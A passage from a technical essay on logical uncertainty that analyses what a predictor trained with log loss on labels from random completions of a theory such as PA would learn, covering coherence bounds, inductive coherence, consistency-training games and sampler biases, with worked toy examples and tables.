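Expelling constraints that reject both φ and "not φ" also ensures that the sampler settles each sentence by a predictable time, so Appel could not simply drop that rule. Appel instead proposes letting a run stop when it reaches a dead end. The probabilities of reaching φ first and of reaching "not φ" first then add up to less than 1, so Appel would rescale them to add up to 1. According to a further note on the post, a program can still compute the rescaled probabilities to any accuracy in a known time, though the time bounds are very loose and Appel left the proof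 for later.

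## What a predictor trained on the labels learns

A sampler has to run many times to estimate the probability of one sentence. A *predictor*, written Q, trained on many labeled sentences would return a probability immediately. What that probability means depends on how the developer groups the labels into training examples.

### The labeling procedure

A developer could train Q as follows.

1. List the axioms of T and all the theorems that anyone has proved from them.
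2. Run a sampler from this list to build a completion T*.
3. Draw sentences to train on, independently of the sampler's run.
4. Label each sentence "true" if T* contains it and "false" if T* contains its negation.
5. Adjust Q to reduce its log loss on these labels.

Demski proposed the sampler as a prior, and Hahn describes P(φ) as the chance that the sentence φ is "labeled true", but neither trains anything on the labels. In an essay on Arbital, Christiano considers training with log loss, but only on sentences that someone can check. Combining the sampler with log-loss training is an extrapolation from these proposals, and the results below about its ideal predictors follow from the definitions and standard facts about log loss. No published experiment seems to have trained a predictor on such labels. The nearest precedent may be *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), in which Grau-Moya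 and colleagues trained neural networks on the output of universal Turing machines to approximate prediction with Solomonoff's prior.

The theorems in step 1 help only a sampler with a time limit, since an ideal sampler never contradicts a theorem anyway. For example, if the list includes Cole's factorization of 2^67 − 1, even a short search will reject "2^67 − 1 is prime".

Skipping step 3 and training on the sampler's own draws, labelled "true" if it keeps them and "false" if it discards them, would bias the labels towards "true", because the first draw of a run can contradict only T. For example, in the toy theory with the axiom "p implies q", a sampler that draws p, "not p", q and "not q" with equal chances always keeps p if it comes up on the first draw. It keeps p half the time on the second draw and 7/16 of the time on the third. The share approaches 3/8, the completion probability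 of p, only for later draws.

Step 4 can take a very long time because Demski's procedure continues until the list contains φ or "not φ". If each extra symbol halves a sentence's chance of being drawn, a sentence of 40 symbols takes around a trillion draws, unless the sampler detects earlier that the kept sentences prove or refute it. In practice, the developer can label only fairly short sentences and has to hope that what Q learns from them carries over to long ones. Christiano distrusts this kind of transfer, and the reason for using completions was to avoid it. The developer could make the sampler draw some long sentences more often, but that would change the completion probabilities.

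### One completion for all the examples

Suppose the developer samples a single completion T* and uses it to label every example. The ideal predictor then gives probability 1 to each sentence in T* and 0 to every other sentence, so its log loss is 0.

This predictor has learned the sampler's random choices along with the theorems. It assigns probability 1 to either "PA is consistent" or "PA is inconsistent", depending on which came up first in the sampling run. In the toy theory, two developers who each sample their own completion get opposite answers about p with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 15/32.

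No program can compute a completion of PA, so no real predictor reaches a loss of 0. But a predictor can get as close as we like without any insight into mathematics. A finite table could store the labels of enough short sentences to cover 99% of the training draws. If the predictor uses this table and assigns probability 1/2 to every other sentence, its average loss is 0.01 bits. A low loss is therefore poor evidence that Q can predict the labels of long sentences.

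### A fresh completion for each example

If the developer instead samples a new completion for every example, the same sentence gets different labels at different times. The label of φ is "true" in a share P(φ) of its appearances. If Q gives φ the probability x, its average loss on φ is

−P(φ) log x − (1 − P(φ)) log(1 − x).

The slope of this expression has the same sign as x − P(φ), so the loss falls until x reaches P(φ) and then rises. The ideal predictor is therefore P. *maximize worst case bayes score*, the post that introduces Garrabrant's rule, uses the same fact to show that no other assignment can beat a coherent one by a fixed margin in every completion.

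In the toy theory P(p) = 3/8, and the best attainable loss on p, with logarithms to base 2, is

−(3/8) log(3/8) − (5/8) log(5/8) ≈ 0.954 bits.

Always answering 1/2 costs 1 bit, which is only slightly worse. Answering 0.9 costs about 2.13 bits.

More training can't reduce the 0.954 bits, because each new run decides the label of p afresh. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) splits a predictor's average loss into the entropy of the data, which no predictor can avoid, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal predictor and the actual one. For a predictor that always answers 1/2 in the toy theory, the divergence is 0.046 bits on p. For PA, the developer would see only the total loss and would not know how much of it was avoidable, since that requires knowing P.

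The calculation treats each sentence separately, so the distribution of training sentences has no effect on the ideal predictor as long as every sentence has some chance of appearing. The distribution inside the sampler does affect the predictor, because it determines P.

The choice of log loss also matters, because a predictor scored only on whether its guesses are right would learn to always pick the more common label. For example, if an axiom requires exactly one of three atoms to be true, and each is true in a third of the runs, this predictor labels all three false, which contradicts the axiom.

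### Several sentences labeled by one completion

An example can also contain several sentences labeled by the same completion, with one label hidden. Q has to predict the hidden label from the visible ones, and each example uses a new completion. Repeating the calculation above for each combination of visible labels shows that the ideal predictor gives the hidden sentence its conditional probability, meaning its share of "true" labels among the runs that produce those visible labels.

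Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, trained networks in this way on other kinds of data. They repeatedly drew a function from a prior, computed its values at some points, and trained a transformer to predict a hidden value from the rest. They prove that minimizing the log loss gives the exact Bayesian prediction if the network can represent it. In our setting, the function is a completion and the points are sentences. The method requires only a way to sample from the prior, but no program can do this exactly for completions of PA.

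In the toy theory, suppose Q is given that q is true. Two completions remain: A (p and q both true), with weight 3/8, and B (only q true), with weight 1/4. The probability of p is then (3/8)/(5/8) = 3/5, which gives an expected loss of 0.971 bits on p. If q is false, the axiom implies that p is false too, so the loss on p is zero. Since q is true in 5/8 of the runs, the average loss on p is about 0.607 bits.

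| Training examples | Ideal answer for p | Average loss on p (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One completion throughout | 1 if the completion is A, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| A fresh completion each time | 3/8 | 0.954 |
| A fresh completion each time, with the label of q visible | 3/5 if q is true, 0 if q is false | 0.607 |

These answers assume that the developer chose the visible sentences without looking at the sampler's run. Suppose the developer instead shows Q the first literal the sampler kept, and this happens to be q. The run is then equally likely to end in A or in B, so the ideal answer for p is 1/2 instead of 3/5. Eisenstat's update likewise conditions on a theorem having come next, not merely on its being true. A developer who wants Q to learn that update could therefore show it the kept sentences in the order the sampler found them.

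How close real networks come to the ideal depends on the problem. In *Universal priors* (2026), a transformer trained on samples from a prior came "remarkably close" to the exact Bayesian answer where that answer was easy to compute. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) also found good approximations, but the task became harder as the number of components in the mixture grew. PA, which has uncountably many completions, is very different from the problems tested in either paper.

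### Truth and the sampler's choices

For sentences that PA decides, the predictor can learn from the labels what the proof search found to be true, as long as the sampler's check was thorough enough.

The label of an undecidable sentence depends only on the theory, the grammar and the random draws. None of these depends on whether the sentence is true of the ordinary numbers, so the label carries no information about whether it is. For example, the toy sampler gives p probability 3/8 whatever p stands for.

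The labels do add information about how sentences are logically related. No completion makes "ZFC is consistent" true and "PA is consistent" false, so a predictor trained on several labels at a time can learn the connection. A mathematician who accepts that ZFC is consistent could then enter this sentence as a visible label and see Q's predictions for other sentences. Q supplies only the inference, so the truth of those predictions depends on the mathematician's judgment about ZFC.

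The ideal P also separates theorems from undecidable sentences, because Demski's process gives probability 1 to theorems and to nothing else. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, sketched a scheme for learning that boundary directly in an entry from 2003, Notebooks' *Probably Algorithmically True*. Let D be the function that returns 1 for theorems and 0 for all other sentences. No program computes D, but Shalizi proposes to learn approximations to it:

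1. Draw a large random sample of sentences, each with its correct value of D.
2. For each size of neural network, find the network that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample.
3. Choose among these networks, with a penalty for larger ones because they are more prone to overfitting.

Statistical learning theory implies that as the sample grows, the chosen network's error rate on new sentences converges in probability to the lowest rate any network can achieve. Shalizi argues that this lowest rate is 0. The network chosen at each sample size is computable, even though D is not.

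Shalizi calls the argument "merely an amusement" and warns that it contains at least one fatal error, without identifying it. One clear gap is the source of the labels, since a program can confirm that a sentence is a theorem by finding a proof but has no general way to confirm that a sentence is not one. If the developer assigns 0 to every sentence without a short proof, the network learns which sentences have short proofs. The error's convergence to 0 is also less impressive than it sounds, because the error is an average over random sentences. A big enough table would achieve it too, for the same reason as with a single completion.

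Shalizi's labels involve no arbitrary choices, since every sentence either is a theorem or isn't. But they don't indicate whether an undecidable sentence is true. "PA is consistent" and "PA is inconsistent" both get 0, whereas a completion marks one of them true. Correct values of D are also harder to obtain than a completion, because anyone who had them could solve the halting problem, which some completions aren't enough to do.

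### Predicting the guesses

Christiano objects that a learner trained on people's best guesses only predicts the guesses, and this applies to completion labels too. According to the Arbital essay, training on best guesses "doesn't really buy us anything from a control perspective". Christiano wants a way to direct powerful learners at questions whose answers nobody can check, and a learner trained to match existing guesses isn't rewarded for improving on them. With completions, the guesses come from the sampler, and an ideal Q reproduces them exactly, as derived above.

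One can reply that predicting the guesses is useful when the guesses are slow to make. Appel notes in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* that running a sampler many times and counting the results is simple but not very efficient. For a probability near 1/2, a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 runs, and each run may involve an enormous number of draws and consistency checks. A trained network answers a query in one pass.

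The speedup can be large. In one test, Müller and colleagues used Gaussian processes, a standard family of random functions. The settings were unknown, so nobody could compute the exact Bayesian answer. Their network was more than 200 times faster than one common approximation, 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than another, and more accurate than both. These figures exclude training time, which would be long for completions because every example with a fresh completion needs its own run of the sampler. Q would save time overall only for someone with a great many questions about sentences similar to those the sampler can label.

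The predictor's errors may also be concentrated where they matter. Li and Teng study a predictor trained on tasks drawn from a prior, whose average loss exceeds the ideal by at most η. Averaged over tasks, the approximation adds a prediction error of only about η. But in a single task that the prior draws with probability w, the added error over the whole sequence can be about η/w, and they prove that this bound is tight up to a constant factor. They construct a bad case by making the predictor answer as if tossing a coin for a long stretch after an opening that is rare in training, which hardly changes the training loss. Q might make similar errors when given an unusual combination of visible labels.

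Their analysis also supports adding training data for tasks that are important but rare. A developer of Q can do this safely by drawing important sentences more often in step 3. The ideal predictor stays the same, and mistakes on those sentences add more to the training loss.

The reply doesn't answer the objection about undecidable sentences, because the sampler's guesses about them have no connection to truth, and producing those guesses faster doesn't help. On decidable sentences, Q can improve on its labels only for sentences it hasn't trained on, so the developer is again relying on transfer. In the chain of implications from p0 to p100, for example, a sampler with too short a time limit labels the theorem p100 false in about half of the runs. A network that had learned the pattern from the shorter cases might give p100 a probability of 0.99. But if p100 is in the training data, the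 average loss for this answer is about 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for answering 1/2, so training pushes Q away from the correct answer and towards the sampler's.

### Whether consistency picks out truth

Real networks might still depart from the ideal in a helpful direction, because true statements fit together better than false ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a similar idea by training small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version of the data and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other.

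Krestnikov then compared the probability that a model gave to the correct solution with the total for all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the training frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability. The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59.0% against random errors but only 48.8% against the consistent false rule. Across all four model sizes, the correct solution's share against the false rule ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the false solutions being slightly shorter, which makes them more probable. In larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was about 55–57% against random errors and 49–51% against a consistent rule.

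The result for the false rule is what log loss predicts. If two answers appear equally often and the model can learn both, the ideal predictor gives each 1/2. Random errors are harder to learn, so the models fall short of the ideal on them, in a way that happens to favour the correct answer. The advantage is modest, and on the main data it appeared only in the 86-million-parameter model. Krestnikov withdrew an earlier claim that models resist false rules more when the rules take longer to describe, because better controls did not support it. The one exception to the general pattern was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each solution. It left the correct answer with 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

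Falsehoods are harder to detect in completions than in Krestnikov's false rules, which someone could refute with ordinary arithmetic. A completion that contains "PA is inconsistent" has no contradiction for a model to detect. Even a time-limited sampler's mistakes tend to be consistent with each other, as when it rejects the factorization of 2^67 − 1 to fit an earlier mistake.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to have pretrained models label data without any human answers. The algorithm searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that satisfy a few simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same problem can't both be right. A model fine-tuned on these labels reached 77.0% accuracy at judging solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% for one fine-tuned on the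 true labels. On a test of common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%.

However, logical consistency contributed little to these results. Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important part of their score, and found that the consistency rules mainly prevented degenerate solutions, such as giving every item the same label. An older method that relies on logical consistency in the model's internal activations reached only 67.0% and 63.0% on the same two tasks. The algorithm also works only for concepts the model already has. When the "better" of two poems was secretly defined as the one that mentioned the sun, it did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes such methods as semi-supervised overall, since the pretrained model serves as the prior. A sampler that starts from axioms and a random grammar lacks the human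 knowledge that a pretrained model contains.

Even with a pretrained model, the labels can follow something other than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods that use no labels or only labels for easier tasks. When the prompt included a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. On statements by politicians, nearly all the methods tracked political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy.

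Canavan and colleagues also mixed the mathematics problems with political value judgments, which a good method should score near the middle. Every method was almost as confident about the value judgments as about the mathematics. A predictor trained on a single completion would be similarly overconfident about undecidable sentences, because each one always has the same label. With a fresh completion for each example, an undecidable sentence is sometimes labeled true and sometimes false, so log loss favors a probability in between.

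## Which laws of probability the predictor keeps

If every training example uses a fresh completion, the ideal predictor Q equals the completion probability P. Since P is a mixture of completions, Q is coherent. A predictor that has memorized a single completion is coherent too, since one completion with weight 1 is also a mixture. An ideal predictor that sees some labels is also coherent, as long as those labels stay the same from question to question.

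Coherence can fail when the context changes. Suppose a developer combines labels from two samplers for the toy theory ("p implies q"), one that always settles p first and one that always settles q first, and formats the two sets of examples differently. The ideal Q learns to recognize the formats and gives p probability 1/2 in the first and 1/4 in the second. A trader could then buy a bet on p at 0.25, sell the same bet at 0.50, and keep 0.25 whether or not p is true. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves a general version of this for text by writers who contradict one another and have different styles. More data doesn't help, because log loss scores each answer separately and has no penalty for giving different answers to the same question.

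### Small errors in the predictions

A real predictor Q only approximates P. If each of its predictions is within ε of P, then Q(φ) + Q(not φ) differs from 1 by at most 2ε, because each term contributes an error of at most ε. Counting terms in the same way gives a bound for the other laws.

| Law | Largest violation | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem has probability 1 | ε | 0.01 |
| A sentence and its negation add up to 1 | 2ε | 0.02 |
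| If φ implies ψ, then φ is no more probable than ψ | 2ε | 0.02 |
| P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) | 3ε | 0.03 |
| k exclusive and exhaustive sentences add up to 1 | kε | 0.01k |

The last bound gets weak quickly. If ε = 0.1, the probabilities of the ten claims about the 10^100th digit of π can add up to 1.9, with 1 for the true claim and 0.1 for each of the other nine.

Conditional probabilities computed from Q can be far off even when ε is small. Suppose P(ψ) = 0.02 and P(φ and ψ) = 0.01, so φ has probability 1/2 given ψ. With ε = 0.01, Q could assign 0.01 to ψ and 0.02 to "φ and ψ". The computed probability of φ given ψ would then be 0.02/0.01 = 2, which exceeds 1.

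The bounds also limit the profit a trader can guarantee. Dragonevskiy restates a known result that if a trader's bets add up to at most one share, the largest profit the trader can guarantee equals the distance from Q to the nearest coherent assignment. Distance here means the largest change to any single probability. In the earlier betting example, p had probability 0.6 and q had probability 0.5. Changing both to 0.55 makes them coherent, and a trader who sells half a share of p and buys half a share of q is sure of a profit of 0.05. So if every prediction is within ε of P, nobody can guarantee a profit above ε per share.

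A predictor can obey the laws of probability and still be wrong about the sampler. For example, a predictor that gives p and q probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 is coherent, but it is wrong if the sampler's probabilities are 3/8 and 5/8.

### What a low training loss guarantees

Developers measure loss, not the distance from P. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, connects the two. If Q's expected log loss on φ exceeds the best possible loss by d nats (units of natural logarithm), then

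|Q(φ) − P(φ)| ≤ √(d/2).

An excess of 0.02 nats therefore allows an error of up to 0.1. This bound is nearly tight, since predicting 0.6 when P(φ) = 0.5 gives an excess of about 0.0204 nats. Halving the permitted error requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. The error is smaller for theorems, where the excess is −log Q(φ), so 0.02 nats means that Q(φ) is about 0.98.

But training controls only the average loss over the sentences drawn. If the average excess is 0.0002 nats, at most 1% of draws can have an excess above 0.02 nats, so Q is within 0.1 of P on at least 99% of draws. On the rest, Q can be very far from P. For example, a theorem that is drawn once in a million times could have an excess of 200 nats, in which case Q gives it a probability of about 10^-87.

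This matters for coherence because most of the laws relate several sentences, some of which may be drawn much less often than others. In the splitting rule, "φ and ψ" is longer than φ. If it has ten more symbols and each extra symbol halves the chance of being drawn, it is drawn about a thousand times less often. An error on "φ and ψ" then adds about a thousand times less to the average loss than the same error on φ, so Q can be accurate on φ and still break the rule.

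Current language models, which nobody trained on completions of a theory, also do better on simple laws than on complicated ones. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven models for the probability of an event, and separately for the probabilities needed to calculate it by splitting into cases. The questions were about topics such as the reliability of a news source, not mathematics. Probabilities that should add up to 1 did so almost everywhere. On the splitting rule, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average, but Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. These inconsistencies varied from item to item, so subtracting a fixed correction would not remove them.

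Larger inconsistencies accompanied larger errors in every model, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Checking coherence can therefore help find bad predictions even when nobody knows the right answer. Better calibration does not replace this check, because methods that reduce calibration error can leave violations of the probability laws unchanged, according to *Beyond Calibration* (2026).

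### A sentence that the predictor gets wrong

No computable predictor can be fully coherent over PA, since it would yield a computable completion. We can also construct a particular sentence that it gets badly wrong. Given any computable Q, we write a program D that computes Q's probability for the sentence "D returns true" and then does the opposite. If the probability is above 1/2, D returns false. Otherwise it returns true. (D can refer to its own code by the recursion theorem.)

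D always finishes, so PA proves what it returns. If D returns false, Q gave a probability above 1/2 to a sentence that PA refutes. If D returns true, Q gave a probability of at most 1/2 to a sentence that PA proves. Either way, Q is wrong by at least 1/2 about a sentence that PA decides.

So for any ε below 1/2, no computable predictor is within ε of P on every sentence. The bounds in the table can apply to a finite set of sentences, or to most of the sentences a developer draws, but not to the whole language.

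We have some choice about which law to give up. The propositional sampler has computable probabilities and obeys every law that we can check with truth tables. If it also gave every theorem of PA probability 1, it would be fully coherent, which is impossible for computable probabilities. So a computable predictor that keeps the truth-table laws must give some theorems a probability below 1.

The sentence about D may not be a serious problem in practice, because it has to contain a description of Q, which for a large network could mean writing out billions of weights. A short program that reproduces the whole training run would also work, though, and would make the sentence much shorter. Training on such sentences doesn't solve the problem, because the retrained predictor has a different D.

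### Inductive coherence

Approximations that become coherent in the limit avoid this impossibility, but their estimates can be arbitrary until a proof is found. *Logical Induction* gives the example of a program whose output on input 7 might be 0 or 1. An approximation could assign 100% probability to each of the two outputs until it has run the program, and still be coherent in the limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a stronger property that also constrains the intermediate estimates. They call a sequence of sentences φ1, φ2, φ3, … *quickly computable* if some program prints them in order and reaches φn in time polynomial in n. The sentences must be quick to write down but may be very slow to prove. For example, φn might state that a certain slow program returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n.

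Write Mn(φ) for the estimate that an approximation gives φ at iteration n. The approximation is *inductively coherent* with respect to T if it meets three conditions:

1. Mn(⊥) approaches 0, where ⊥ is a fixed contradiction.
2. Mn(φn) converges whenever the sequence is quickly computable and T proves that each φn implies φn+1.
3. Mn(φn) + Mn(ψn) + Mn(χn) approaches 1 whenever all three sequences are quickly computable and T proves, for each n, that exactly one of φn, ψn and χn is true.

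Most of the work is done by condition 3. If every φn is a theorem, then exactly one of φn, ⊥ and ⊥ is true, so Mn(φn) + 2Mn(⊥) approaches 1. The second term vanishes by condition 1. Hence

**Mn(φn) approaches 1 for every quickly computable sequence of theorems,**

even if the shortest proof of φn grows far faster than anything the approximation could search through by iteration n.

The theorem on equivalent sentences is just as short. Suppose T proves φn and ψn equivalent for every n. Then exactly one of φn, "not φn" and ⊥ is true, and so is exactly one of ψn, "not φn" and ⊥. Both sums approach 1. Subtracting one from the other leaves

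**Mn(φn) − Mn(ψn) approaches 0.**

Condition 3 covers only three sentences at a time, but it extends to longer lists. If A, B, C and D are exclusive and exhaustive, then so are the triples A, B, "C or D" and C, D, "neither C nor D". Each triple's probabilities sum to 1, so the two triples together sum to 2. The probabilities of "C or D" and "neither C nor D" sum to 1, and subtracting them leaves 1 as the sum for A, B, C and D.

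An inductively coherent approximation is also coherent in the limit, because the definition covers sequences that are quick to compute, including those that repeat the same sentence forever. Inductive coherence also gives a guarantee along a sequence of different sentences. If they are all theorems, then for any tolerance, say 0.01, there is an iteration N after which the nth estimate for the nth theorem is always within 0.01 of 1. The definition sets no limit on N, which could be 10 or 10^100. *Logical Induction* derives the same result for sequences of theorems from its betting criterion, also without a limit on N.

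### Which sampler has the property

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Algorithm 2, their time-limited version of the program-drawing process, is inductively coherent. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, an earlier post, calls this property "uniform coherence". It sketches a proof that uses the same idea and credits the proof mainly to Benja Fallenstein.

If a sequence of theorems φ1, φ2, … can be computed quickly, a single program prints all of it. Algorithm 2 draws 2^n strings at iteration n, so as n grows it almost certainly draws this program. Theorems cannot contradict a consistent set, so the algorithm can reject the sequence only if the programs it accepted earlier contain a contradiction it has not yet found. For any given earlier programs, it finds such a contradiction once n is large enough. For large n, the algorithm therefore almost certainly accepts φn without having found a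 proof of it.

For condition 3, the algorithm must also settle each of φn, ψn and χn. A program that prints just one of them takes a fixed number of bits, k, plus about 2 log₂ n bits to specify n, so a draw produces it with probability about 2^−k/n². If k = 20, the expected number of such draws is about 1 at iteration 30 and about 650 at iteration 40. Another program prints "exactly one of φn, ψn and χn is true" for every n. Once that program is accepted, the algorithm's check forces exactly one of the three into the set.

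The proof does not carry over to Demski's sampler, which draws single sentences, though this does not show that the sampler lacks the property. *Why the Modified Demski Prior is Better than the Original* explains the difference. Demski's sampler can draw "every sentence that this program prints is true" after it has already kept "this program prints some false sentence", and it then has to reject the new sentence. The sentence it kept can be consistent with PA even if everything the program prints is a theorem. In the program-drawing process, an earlier draw can block the program's list of sentences only by contradicting finitely many of them.

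The guarantee is about the iteration reached, and Mn may take exponential time or longer to compute. No inductively coherent approximation can run in time polynomial in n and the length of the sentence. To see why, suppose Mn did. Let Dn be a program that does to Mn what D did to Q, and let dn be the sentence "Dn returns true". We could then quickly work out which of dn and "not dn" is true and list the true ones. Because this list would be a quickly computable sequence of theorems, their estimates would have to approach 1. But Dn ensures that the estimate for dn is on the wrong side of 1/2, and the estimates for dn and "not dn" add up to nearly 1, so the estimates for the true sentences can't approach 1.

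A predictor trained on Algorithm 2's labels is not guaranteed to have the property either, because its average error can be small while its error on a particular statement is large. Suppose φn contains the number n in binary and each symbol halves the chance of being drawn. Then φn is drawn with probability roughly proportional to 1/n. If the developer trains a new predictor at each iteration, the predictor's average excess loss has to fall faster than 1/n to ensure that the error on φn vanishes. If the length of φn grows in proportion to n, the loss has to fall exponentially.

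### Training on consistency directly

A developer could penalize a predictor for breaking the laws of probability rather than rely on it to learn them from the labels. Christiano's essay on Arbital proposes a game between the predictor and a second learner, the challenger. The language has no quantifiers, and a formula with a variable counts as a claim about every value of that variable.

1. The challenger picks some sentences that it expects Q to treat inconsistently.
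2. Q gives each sentence a probability, without seeing the others.
3. If the probabilities violate a constraint, Q pays a penalty and the challenger receives a reward. Christiano suggests the total Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q's probabilities and the closest consistent ones.

The challenger can use four constraints:

- Q(φ) = Q(φ and ψ) + Q(φ and not ψ);
- adding a special case to a general claim leaves its probability unchanged, so "x + 0 = x, and 5 + 0 = 5" is as probable as "x + 0 = x";
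- obviously equivalent sentences have equal probabilities;
- a sentence that has been observed to be true has probability 1.

For example, if Q gives 0.6 and 0.4 to two obviously equivalent sentences, the closest consistent choice is 0.5 for both, and the penalty is about 0.04 nats. If the challenger uses only observations, the game reduces to ordinary supervised learning, but the other constraints need no labels. A predictor that satisfied all four constraints everywhere would correspond to a distribution over models that fit the observations, and so to a mixture of completions.

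No predictor becomes fully consistent, so the challenger can always find more inconsistencies and training never converges. Q is only guaranteed to become consistent on the kinds of questions the challenger tends to ask. Someone who cares about a particular sentence φ needs the challenger to ask about sentences that bear on φ, but its reward doesn't favor those questions. Christiano considers this the scheme's most important deficiency and writes that without a correction "the whole thing is useless".

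The essay offers some tentative repairs. The challenger's reward could depend on how strongly its question correlates with φ under Q. A third learner could estimate relevance, starting from φ and spreading to logically related sentences. Or the reward could be larger for inconsistencies among simple sentences. Christiano has no principled reason to expect any of these to work. The penalties also cover only violations of the four constraints, so Q loses nothing by ignoring a pattern that is merely very likely to hold.

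Combining the game with completion labels would address some weaknesses of each. The labels determine which coherent probabilities Q should learn, which the game alone doesn't do. The labels cover only fairly short sentences, but a challenger in the game can also ask about long ones. P is an ideal predictor for both, because it is coherent and so never incurs a penalty in the game.

With a time-limited sampler, they can conflict. In the chain of implications from p0 to p100, a sampler that stops searching too early labels p100 false about half the time. If Q learns this and gives p0 probability 1 and p100 probability 0.5, its probabilities must drop by at least 0.005 at some link. The challenger can find such a link by repeatedly halving the chain and keeping the half with the steeper average drop. But for small gaps the penalty shrinks with the square of the gap, so Q can spread one large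 error over a hundred links and receive only a small penalty in any round.

Dragonevskiy tested a related scheme on language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using a trader that bets against inconsistent answers. Training against the trader reduced the profit it could make by betting on a claim and its negation by a factor of about 100, but half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewarded calibration prevented the collapse without reducing accuracy on the task. Log loss on the labels could do the same for a predictor trained on completions. Dragonevskiy also found that the 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent but almost maximally confident on most items, so some of its coherence reflected overconfidence.

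### A game of consistent descriptions

*On Learning to Prove* (Huang, 2019) proposes a game in which two copies of a learner play each other, as in self-play training for chess and Go. The players work with descriptions of possible worlds that specify which kinds of objects exist and how they relate, up to some depth of detail. On each turn, a player either challenges the current description as inconsistent or selects a more detailed version of it. A challenger wins if the description is inconsistent and loses otherwise.

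With perfect play the game never ends, because every consistent description has a consistent refinement. The players' increasingly detailed descriptions would together settle every sentence, so they would amount to a completion. Perfect play is therefore not computable, and even judging a challenge requires a consistency test. Huang suggests replacing that test with a limited one that searches to a fixed depth.

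Undecidable statements contribute to learning in this game, as they do with completion labels. Players have to tell consistent descriptions from inconsistent ones, and a description can be consistent without being provable. But Huang did not implement the game, and the number of descriptions makes a direct implementation infeasible. Even with a single two-place relation and descriptions that mention only two objects at a time, there are 2^512 descriptions. Huang suggests grouping similar descriptions together, which saves space but makes some theorems impossible to prove this way.

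## Statistical patterns the labels miss

A predictor's probabilities can satisfy every law of probability and still fail to reflect how often similar statements are true. If 90% of the statements on a long list are true and nothing else connects them, 0.9 seems the right probability for each one. Demski's sampler gives a different probability, which is about 0.5 for the statements with the shortest names. Christiano pointed out the discrepancy at the December 2013 workshop, and Hahn wrote it up.

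### Nine true statements out of ten

Ten atoms, s1 to s10, are enough to show the effect, with the axiom that exactly nine of them are true. Suppose each name is so much longer than the last that the sampler always settles the atoms in order, and that it is equally likely to draw an atom or its negation.

Both s1 and "not s1" are consistent with the axiom, so s1 is true with probability 0.5. If s1 is false, s2 must be true. Otherwise, a fair coin flip also decides s2, so s2 is true with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75. By the same reasoning, s3 is true with probability 0.875. Each of the first nine atoms is false only if every earlier flip gave "true" and its own flip gave "false". The last atom is false only if the first nine are all true, which has probability 1/512.

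| Statement | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 | s8 | s9 | s10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.969 | 0.984 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Symmetry | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both rows are coherent. There are ten ways to settle the atoms, one for each possible exception, and the sampler gives them weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/512 and 1/512, which add up to 1. The probabilities in each row add up to 9, as the axiom requires. The bias comes from the fixed order, as in the toy theory. A sampler that still used coin flips but settled the atoms in a uniformly random order would give each atom probability 0.9.

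A well-trained predictor reproduces the bias. If every example uses a fresh completion, half of the labels for s1 are "true", so predicting 0.5 minimizes the expected log loss. The average loss is 1 bit for 0.5 and 1.74 bits for 0.9, so training pushes the predictor away from 0.9, the sensible answer.

The bias would make predictions worse on real statements. Suppose the exception is equally likely to be any of the ten. Always answering 0.9 then gives an average log loss of 0.47 bits per statement, compared with 0.70 bits for the sampler's probabilities.

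### The long list

Hahn's example has 10^100 atoms, φ(1), φ(2) and so on, of which exactly 90% are true. The sampler flips a fair coin for each atom it draws until it has labeled 10^99 false, which takes about 2 × 10^99 flips. It then has to label the remaining atoms, roughly 8 × 10^99, true.

How much this distorts an atom's probability depends on when the sampler tends to draw it. Suppose each atom's name contains its number in digits, and each extra digit divides the chance of drawing the atom by eleven, as in Demski's grammar. If we ignore compound sentences, the probabilities are as follows.

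| Length of n | Share of the list | Probability of φ(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 98 digits or fewer | 1% | 0.50 |
| 99 digits | 9% | 0.61 |
| 100 digits | 90% | 0.93 |

The average is still 0.9, and most atoms are close to it. But the exceptions include the atoms for every number that anyone is likely to write down, and for some very long numbers. Hahn considers the number c obtained by multiplying a tower of four 7s by π, rounding down and keeping the last hundred digits. In a language that can express this calculation, φ(c) is a fairly short sentence, so the sampler tends to settle it early. As a result, φ(c) gets about 0.5 even though c has no known connection with φ.

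### Whether the bias matters

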